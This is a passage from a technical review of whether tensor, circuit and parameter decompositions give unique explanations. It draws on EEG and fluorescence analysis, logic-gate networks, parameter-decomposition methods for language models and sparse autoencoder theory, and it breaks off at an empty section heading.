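An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. In 2004, Fumikazu Miwakeichi and colleagues recorded five people at rest and during mental arithmetic, then arranged the signal strength in a tensor by electrode, time and frequency. Each term in a CP decomposition of this tensor has a scalp map, a time course and a frequency spectrum.

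Two terms appeared in all five people. One peaked in the alpha range (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second), was strongest at the back of the head, and increased at rest. The other peaked in the theta range (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), was strongest at the front, and increased during arithmetic. Both patterns agree with what neuroscientists had found by other methods.

However, the physics only partly supports the CP model. Voltages from different brain sources add up, but signal strength depends on the square of the voltage. If two sources produce voltages u and v at an electrode, the squared voltage is u² + 2uv + v². The middle term averages out only if the sources are uncorrelated. Each source must also keep the same map and spectrum while its strength changes. A rhythm that speeds up or travels across the brain would need several terms, and none of them would be a separate source.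 The response to mental arithmetic and the agreement with earlier findings are therefore better evidence for the two rhythms than the uniqueness of the decomposition is.

### What made the unique terms informative

Recent work on reproducibility also treats uniqueness as one of several requirements. *Unsupervised EHR-based Phenotyping via Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2022) reviews methods that search health records for groups of patients with similar diagnoses and treatments. It calls uniqueness essential for interpretation, because a model without a unique solution is arbitrary, but it lists computational reproducibility, choosing the number of components and validating them as separate challenges. *Reproducibility in Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2022), by Tülay Adali and colleagues, likewise considers both uniqueness and how well a model matches the data.

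In the fluorescence experiments, chemists had good reason to expect rank-one terms before computing any. They could measure a pure compound and confirm that its emission spectrum keeps its shape when the excitation wavelength changes, and that its signal is proportional to its concentration. If the signals of the compounds in a mixture add, and the model has the right number of terms, the compounds form a valid decomposition. A uniqueness theorem then shows that there is no other, so the fitted terms must be the compounds. Without this physical evidence, the decomposition would still be unique, but there would be no reason to think that its terms correspond to anything in the sample.

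The architecture of a bilinear layer ensures that each hidden unit contributes a rank-one term, much as the design of a CDMA system does for each user. This does not show that each hidden unit is a separate mechanism. For recorded activations, no law like the one for dilute solutions establishes that a mechanism contributes a rank-one term, so a researcher needs separate evidence that it does.

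## Tests on small networks with known mechanisms

Chemists can test a decomposition on mixtures they prepared themselves. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is a network small enough that researchers can list every candidate explanation, or one trained on a task whose solution they already know.

### Listing every explanation of a logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each, and one output per gate, with k between 2 and 5. They then searched each network for explanations using two methods that researchers also apply to larger models.

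One search starts with circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside a circuit and kept the circuit only if it still computed the gate without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. The gates in each layer had to produce the values in the next.

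The other search starts with an algorithm, written as a formula such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate set of neurons, the researchers copied its activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then compared the output with the formula's prediction. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, and a candidate passed only if its accuracy was 100%.

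For one XOR network with k = 3, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. That makes 45,543 explanations in total. The other search covered only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with 159 different placements in total.

As network size increased from k = 2 to k = 5, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so passing these tests is not evidence that training produced the structure.

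Exhaustive search is impossible in larger networks, but Méloux and colleagues found a counterexample in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contain 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### How different the explanations are

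Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network. Two neurons in its first hidden layer can each stand for either of two gates, depending on the threshold:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −0.003: "not both inputs are 1" | 0.321: "neither input is 1" |
| Second neuron | 0.230: "not both inputs are 1" | 0.693: "neither input is 1" |

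In 12 of the readings, the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither". In the other 12, the roles are reversed. The thresholds show that both neurons are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Each neuron can be described more simply as tracking how many inputs are 1. This description fits all 24 readings, but the search could not return it because it allowed each neuron only two values.

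Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and four passed. All four express "A or B, but not both", some with a redundant step. None builds XOR from "A but not B" and "B but not A", so the test ruled out that way of computing the gate. It did not determine where the network holds the value of "A or B", which could be in either of two neurons.

### Stricter tests or a class of explanations

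Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always give a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this preference is enough, and ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two circuits tie for smallest. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, so A and B are each a smallest circuit. The two are interchangeable, so any criterion that treats A and B alike ranks them equally.

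Intervening on single neurons can distinguish the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. As we add interventions, the set of explanations that predict every result exactly can only shrink or stay the same, but in a large network we don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations.

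The same remedy could decide between some of the 24 readings. Two of them differ only in the output gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are neurons in the second hidden layer. The gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher could set both neurons to low values by hand and check the output.

Researchers can also restrict how an algorithm's variables map onto activations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a sufficiently flexible mapping can reach high interchange intervention accuracy even if the network does not implement the algorithm. But a restriction is an assumption, like the SVD's requirement that singular vectors be orthogonal, and it may not be strict enough. In the circuit search, Méloux and colleagues allowed only a threshold on each neuron and still found thousands of readings.

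A different reply is that several explanations may be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which assume different entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, uniqueness may not matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

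Researchers can test whether the members of such a class amount to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. Circuits extracted with rare and common tokens contained different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs with tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

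These tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests detected the difference in six such models. The main result is therefore good evidence that the copying circuits are interchangeable, at least at the level of whole heads and layers.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports circuits that are not interchangeable in function. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same task behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Two circuits that reproduce the same behaviour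 therefore may not share a mechanism.

### Splitting weights into removable parts

These searches mostly take the network's neurons or components as given. Ablation-based parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parameter subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

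A subcomponent measures how much of the direction v the input contains and writes that amount along u. The number of subcomponents C can exceed the rank of W, because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, a 2×5 matrix has rank at most 2 but might handle five separate features, one per column.

Algebra alone doesn't make the subcomponents unique. Even if we use as few as the rank allows, we can mix them as freely as the abilities in the test-score matrix, and extra subcomponents allow even more decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring that the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on each input, and that any combination of the others can be removed without changing its output.

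The method trains such a decomposition using small auxiliary networks that assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so one with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. Training penalises changes in the output, large importances, and any difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents.

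Here is an example of how this can select one decomposition. Suppose that each input contains only one of two features, so it is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1):

```
by column:   (1, 3)(1, 0)ᵀ + (2, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ    = | 1  2 |
mixed:       (1, 3)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −2)(0, 1)ᵀ   = | 3  1 |
```

For the input (1, 0), each decomposition needs only its first subcomponent. For (0, 1), the decomposition by column needs only its second subcomponent, while the mixed one needs both, so training favours the decomposition by column.

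In this simple setting, we can prove uniqueness for any number of features. Suppose every change in the layer's output matters, each input contains a single feature, and one subcomponent is enough for each input. Then all the other subcomponents must give zero on that input. If no column of W is zero and no two are parallel, one subcomponent can't produce the output for two features, so the subcomponents must be the columns themselves. The proof holds even for a 2×5 matrix of rank 2.

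The requirement about parallel columns resembles the k-rank of at least 2 that CP decompositions need. If two columns are parallel, one subcomponent can handle both features with no added penalty. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They describe a toy network with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share neurons, and the sum of each group is still a rank-one matrix. The penalty on importance does not favor separating the eight sums into 64 circuits, so they added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active.

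Unimportant subcomponents must also be removable in any combination, because we can always add a pair uvᵀ and −uvᵀ without changing the sum of the subcomponents. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would not detect such a pair. Removing just one of the two changes the layer's output whenever the input has a component along v. If this also changes the network's output, both count as important and the penalty discourages the pair.

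There appears to be no uniqueness theorem for the objective as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues state without proof that even a tiny penalty on importance should make the decomposition they want a global optimum under ideal conditions, which include exact arithmetic and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Even if this is true, there could be other global optima.

For some matrices, the subcomponents can't be unique. If the network uses every direction of a matrix on every input, every minimal decomposition needs all its subcomponents on every input, and the objective doesn't favour any of these decompositions. At best, the objective then determines the matrix as a whole, as with a block term.

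### What the method recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest network compresses five features, each rarely active, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. They expected the method to find the five columns of the network's 2×5 weight matrix. With 20 subcomponents available, five matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The method did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

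They then inserted an identity matrix between the two steps of each network. The method still recovered the columns, and it split the 2×2 identity matrix into two subcomponents, the minimum possible. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, failed this test.

A harder network computes x + max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, although that matrix has rank at most 50. It split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were all active together and did not individually align with any particular basis. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 subcomponents as a single part of rank 50.

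Bushnaq and colleagues did not know the right answer for the outgoing matrix beforehand. The earlier method had divided it into 100 parts, roughly one per input. When they increased the penalty on importance, their own method also produced about one part per input, but the importances were well below 1 and the output was poorly reconstructed. The poor reconstruction supports treating the matrix as a single rank-50 part. But the result depends on the strength of the penalty, and in a network with unknown mechanisms researchers would have only indirect signs like these.

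Networks that spread the same task over two or three layers gave similar results, but the results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer version, the subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand why. They grouped the subcomponents into larger parts by hand, which was easy only because they knew the task.

### A two-step attention circuit

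*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the method to a transformer with only two layers, both single-head attention. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end of a sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two steps. In the first layer, the token to be predicted is marked by attending to the special token before it. In the second, the final token attends to the marked position and copies the token there.

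The decomposition matched this account. The first layer's query, key and value matrices each needed one subcomponent, as did the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at the position being copied. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single rank-one matrix can't do.

These subcomponents also avoid part of the gauge problem in attention. A gauge change G turns each query subcomponent uvᵀ into (Gu)vᵀ, so the input direction v stays the same, and removing the subcomponent has the same effect. A claim about v is therefore safer than a claim about one row of the query weights, although it still depends on the decomposition being unique.

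However, the decomposed model did not reproduce the first layer's attention accurately, even though its final outputs were almost identical to the original model's. The divergence from the original attention weights was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. So the parts may perform the expected steps without matching everything the original model does. Christensen and Smith caution that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from removing subcomponents.

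### Modular addition without choosing parts

A researcher who only wants to know whether two networks compute the same thing does not need to decompose them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested their tensor similarity measure on a single bilinear layer learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching some limit p. Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown in 2023 how a small transformer solves this task. It represents the numbers a and b by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, then combines them with trigonometric identities such as

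cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a multiple of 2π/p.

A bilinear layer can compute each product on the right in one hidden unit, but the units are not unique. For every angle θ, the same cosine also equals

cos(wa + θ)cos(wb − θ) − sin(wa + θ)sin(wb − θ),

because the shifts cancel when we add the two numbers. The corresponding formula for the sine allows the same shift. A layer can therefore change all its units at a given frequency without changing its function, so only their combined contribution is fixed. Two layers that differ only in θ have a tensor similarity of 1, whereas a direct comparison of their weights could suggest that they work differently.

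Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training and computed the similarity of every pair. The layer fitted its training examples almost immediately, and much later its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect, a pattern known as grokking. The similarities showed that the layer's function kept changing even after this accuracy was perfect. In a separate analysis, the function's frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its minimum.

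The measure covers all Gaussian inputs, including many that never occur in modular addition, so some of the change it detects might have no effect on the task. The frequency analysis and the falling loss are better evidence that the relevant computation was still changing. But sensitivity to unusual inputs can be useful. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Tensor similarity detected the change and traced it to that digit, while comparisons on clean images missed it.

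Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues could not get the frequencies from the similarity score. They had to analyse the layer in terms of sines and cosines, which they knew to do from earlier work on this task.

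## Repeated decompositions of trained weights

Researchers don't have a known set of mechanisms against which to check a decomposition of a network trained on images or ordinary text. They can still repeat the decomposition and see whether they get the same parts. Repeating it on the same weights tests the method. Comparing decompositions of separately trained networks also tests whether training finds the same solution each time, so any disagreement may come from training rather than the method.

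### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Each network multiplies the pixels by an embedding matrix, applies one bilinear layer and computes a score for every class. They calculated the eigenvectors for each class's output direction and projected them back onto the pixels to view them as images.

For digits, the leading eigenvector usually shows a characteristic curve or resembles a typical example. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 pick out the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom segment. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret, but generally show strokes that a 5 lacks. For clothing, the eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. This works because the layer squares the image's dot product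 with each eigenvector. The square is large if the image overlaps only the eigenvector's positive region or only its negative region, and small if it covers both.

The matrix for each digit had 512 eigenvalues, most of them negligible, and keeping only a few of the eigenvectors lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.01%.

The clear pictures depended on how the researchers trained the networks. Without added noise in the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the border. The decomposition had exposed a fault in the classifier, and Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct border patterns that made it misread digits. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Shifting the training images increased it, because the same stroke then appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions.

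Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on one task where they already knew the right answer. The task came from an interpretability challenge to work out a classifier's hidden rule, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. But the task suits the method unusually well, since a squared dot product treats a pattern and its negative alike.

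### Classifiers from different seeds

Recomputing the eigenvectors of one trained classifier gives the same eigenvectors up to sign, as long as the eigenvalues differ. The similarities that Pearce and colleagues report are therefore between different networks. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was higher for larger networks. The top eigenvectors were also mostly similar between networks of slightly different sizes.

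The similarity between two networks can be below 1 even if they compute the same function. The eigenvectors depend on the scale of each coordinate of the embedded image, and different training runs can scale these coordinates differently. In the earlier example with x₁x₂, doubling x₁ changed an eigenvector's direction from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Multiplying the embedding into the tensor before computing the eigenvectors would remove this effect.

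Tensor similarity could show how much of the remaining gap comes from real differences in function. So far, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have mainly applied it to checkpoints from the same training run. Across 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model, tensor similarity showed sharp transitions that a direct comparison of the weights blurred.

The agreement between seeds is good evidence that training on these images leads to similar solutions, but weaker evidence that each eigenvector is a separate step in the computation. To test whether single eigenvectors affect the output, Pearce and colleagues turned one for the digit 3 into a pattern and added it to other images. The classifier mistook these images for 3s more often than when the pattern's pixels were scrambled. Because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, the researchers first had to adjust the pattern to avoid activating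 the others, and the adjusted pattern no longer looked like a 3.

### Bilinear language models

Pearce and colleagues also studied three bilinear language models with 33 million to 335 million parameters. They took the output directions from sparse autoencoders and measured how well a few eigenvectors predicted each feature's activation. On inputs where a feature was active, the correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector. With two, it was above 0.75 for most features.

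These numbers partly reflect the autoencoder. The researchers trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time on the same layer of the largest model, using two eigenvectors per feature throughout:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

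Every column used the same layer weights, and only the output directions changed. The layer therefore has a simple description with two eigenvectors only for well-chosen output directions. Pearce and colleagues compared seeds only for the image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the eigenvectors of separately trained language models also agree.

According to Tarasov and colleagues, a practical obstacle is that deployed language models use gated layers, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. The gate in many current models is x·sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is a constant ½, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, by gradually lowering β during fine-tuning. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change. The eigenvectors of the converted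 model describe its new weights, which may not work in the same way as the old ones.

### What the adversary adds

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which works on ordinary transformers. Like their earlier method, it splits weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents and estimates which of them matter for each token. The earlier method tested the subcomponents it estimated not to matter only by shrinking them by random amounts, which can miss rare but damaging combinations.

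For example, suppose that 100 unimportant subcomponents affect the same output number. Fifty each raise it by 1 and the other 50 each lower it by 1, so their effects cancel. Shrinking each subcomponent by a random amount typically changes the number by about 3, but removing only the 50 that lower it would raise it by 50.

The new method adds an adversary that searches for such combinations. The adversary uses gradient ascent to choose how far to shrink each unimportant subcomponent so that the output changes as much as possible, and training penalises that change. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out this step, an adversary could make the reconstruction of the output worse than random.

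An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, however. When a network stores many circuits in overlapping directions, the inactive circuits add small errors that normally cancel, like the 100 effects in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to call a circuit important merely because an adversary can line up these errors, so during training they carry the adversary's choices over from one batch of text to the next and allow only three adjustments per batch. This makes it hard for the adversary to exploit the quirks of a single text.

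The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Scaling every subcomponent by its estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so the important parts alone leave out much of what it learned.

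The decomposition also withstands only a limited attack. The table shows how far the output moves from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when a fresh adversary has more steps to search:

| Steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original output | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs, but they expect a better method could achieve much more.

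### More capacity and other seeds

If a method divides a network into as many parts as it is given room for, the number of parts reveals little about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original capacity. The number of active subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across this eightfold range, and the quality of the reconstruction hardly changed. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main run uses a different threshold for counting a subcomponent as active.)

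They compared this with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a few active features at a time. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to capacity. A transcoder can replace one general feature with many specialised ones, each for a narrow set of inputs. In a parameter decomposition, specialised parts that are supposed to be inactive would interfere, because training randomly switches them back on, wholly or in part.

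Repeated decompositions can have the same number of parts but different parts. The table of test scores always needs two rank-one terms, but infinitely many pairs fit it. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for parts that had split. When they compared a small transcoder with one eight times as large, 57% of the small one's features had more than one close match in the large one. Between the smallest and largest parameter decompositions, the figure was 2.7%. But subcomponents from different decompositions rarely matched closely at all, so the low figure is only weak evidence against splitting.

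The seed test measures agreement more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same trained model with five random seeds. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these best matches:

| What they compared | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents: output vectors u | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents: input vectors v | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents: whole matrices uvᵀ | 0.28 |
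| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |

All the transcoders in the table have one set of features per layer. Transcoders whose features write to several layers agreed less, with 0.61 for matching layer outputs and 0.35 for matching the final output.

The figure of 0.28 understates how closely the vectors match, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their corresponding vectors. If both vectors match at 0.53, the matrices match at 0.28, and even if both match at 0.81, the matrices match at only 0.66. Before training, the best matches were about 0.13 for the subcomponents' vectors and 0.01 for the whole matrices, so the trained runs agree far more than chance would produce, although they do not find the same parts.

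All five runs used the same stored weights, so different training results or gauge changes can't explain the disagreement. The training signal probably explains much of the gap between parameter decomposition and the best transcoders. Parameter decomposition trains on the final output, and transcoders that also do so agree no better across runs. The averages don't show whether the objective has several equally good solutions or some runs got stuck at worse ones. Chemists handle this by comparing only the runs that reach the same lowest error.

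Bushnaq and colleagues doubt there is a single correct decomposition. Neural networks learn easily partly because many settings of the weights work well, and they suggest there may likewise be a space of equally good decompositions. They consider agreement between seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness to the network's computation.

The transcoder results support part of this argument. The transcoders that agree best across seeds are also the ones whose features split when capacity grows, so agreement at one size did not mean that they had found a fixed set of mechanisms. The argument also limits what researchers can conclude from one run. If several decompositions are equally faithful, researchers need support from the others before claiming that the network contains a particular subcomponent. They can still use one run to make claims about the effect of removing that subcomponent,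 because they can test the effect directly on the network.

### A challenge from larger models

The online announcement of the method, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, dispute this. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models and gave a language model five texts at a time. Four activated the same part, and the judge had to pick out the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

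| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On their own small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found scores close to those of transcoders after ignoring importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold on the two larger models, but the scores stayed near chance. This is a serious reason to doubt that the result holds for larger models, although Cao and colleagues developed a competing method and decomposed single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices of their model together.

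Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they use activations to choose among them. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the weight parts, and each part switches on and off with one of the autoencoder's features. The active parts must also reproduce the matrix's output. When the researchers removed selected parts from Qwen-3-8B's weights, the effect on the intended feature was 6.7 times as concentrated as when they removed randomly chosen parts. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9.

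But their method does not require the parts to add up to the original matrix, or to be removable in any combination. It may also inherit the instability of sparse autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that some sparse autoencoder features rarely reappear with another seed, even when the subspaces those features span do.

### Are attention heads the right units?

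A softmax attention layer's function determines its heads as long as their QK matrices differ. But in the second attention layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents have weight in all six heads, so these subcomponents do not correspond to individual heads.

A subcomponent can span heads because the method stacks the heads' query weights into one matrix. Here is an example with two heads that each have a single query dimension:

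```
head 1: | 1  1 |  =  (1, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ
head 2: | 2  2 |  =  (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ
```

Both heads read the same direction, so one subcomponent can serve both, whereas dividing the matrix by head would require two. The theorem about heads allows either description of the query weights, but the penalty on important subcomponents favours the one with a shared subcomponent.

The best evidence for computation spread across heads concerns attention to recent tokens. One head in this layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference. The heads seem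 to collect different information from those tokens, since their OV matrices read from subspaces that overlap no more than random subspaces would.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, over short distances in some heads and long distances in others. Treating each head as a unit would therefore hide that one head takes part in several behaviours and that the same behaviour can involve several heads.

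However, the two subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens matter at 97% and nearly 100% of positions. In the comments on the announcement, one of the developers concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all in use on every token. So the method might merge the heads' circuits for finding recent tokens even if each head had its own. Removing the shared query direction from one head at a time would better test whether the heads depend on each other.

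The evidence from subcomponents that matter at fewer positions is mixed. The punctuation subcomponent matters at only 16% of positions but affects attention in almost every head. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when they follow "it" or "there". It works almost entirely through two heads.

The size of a subcomponent's weights in each head does not reliably show which heads it acts in. A gauge change that doubles a head's query weights and halves its key weights also doubles the size of every query subcomponent in that head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also multiply each query vector by the key vectors it interacts with, accounting for the rotary encoding. The gauge change does not affect these products, and they indicate the same two heads for the verb subcomponent.

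One reason to keep heads as units is that each head has its own softmax, so more attention to one token means less for the others only within the same head. The same query subcomponent can therefore have a strong effect in one head and almost none in another where a different token already has most of the attention. An explanation that uses shared subcomponents still has to treat each head separately at the softmax.

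Heads have also proved useful in practice. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit of heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of the model's attention and feed-forward matrices without using labels from that circuit. Some of the resulting parts matched the known roles of several heads, including one that detects repeated names and one that keeps later heads from choosing the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from this last head suppressed most of its expected attention.

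Even there, the useful parts were smaller than heads. One head attends to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current name. Cao and colleagues traced this behavior to a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names. The key part did not distinguish a token after "John" from a token after any other name, so they suspect that some mechanisms need a finer decomposition.

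## Three-way decompositions of recorded activations

Researchers usually store recorded activations in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the residual stream. To look for features, they write the table as a product FD, where each row of D is one feature's direction and F holds each feature's strength on each token. As with the test scores, an invertible matrix can mix the features without changing the product. A third mode can remove this ambiguity, but researchers who study language models have mostly relied on sparsity instead.

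### When sparsity makes features unique

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that computes feature strengths from an activation vector, and a decoder that sums the feature directions, weighted by those strengths. Training makes the sum resemble the original vector while keeping most strengths at zero. The list of directions, called the dictionary, can contain more directions than the vector has coordinates.

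Suppose activations have two coordinates and the network uses three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one feature is active on each token, all the activations lie on three lines through the origin. A dictionary of three features that reconstructs each activation from a single feature must have one feature along each line, so it is unique up to order and scale. If two features are active at once, the activations fill the plane, and any two directions that aren't parallel can reconstruct them all.

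Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a general version in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* If at most s features are active at a time, every set of 2s directions in the dictionary must be linearly independent (a k-rank of at least 2s), because otherwise two different sets of active features could produce the same activation. If this condition holds and there are enough samples, every other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most s active features at a time has the same features.

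In the proof, activations that share the same s active features fill an s-dimensional subspace, which any alternative dictionary must also reproduce with s features. The individual features are found by intersecting these subspaces. For s = 2, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in the line of feature 1. If feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, it appears only in their common plane, so no intersection isolates it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that sparse autoencoders can't separate two features that always occur together by reconstruction alone.

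Hillar and Sommer show that s + 1 random samples for each possible set of s active features are enough. That is 2,240 samples for 16 features with three active at a time, and more than 10¹⁸² for 16,384 features with 64 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that for dictionaries with n features and n coordinates, on the order of n log n samples are enough if the strengths follow a suitable random model.

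*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest strengths. On artificial data with 8 coordinates, 16 features and three active at a time, the learned features had a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. An autoencoder that only penalised large strengths reached 0.63. But the theorem requires perfect reconstruction and a dictionary of the right size. With 160 learned features for data with 80 true ones, the match with the true features was still 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several learned features could stand for the same true one.

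### Retraining with a new seed

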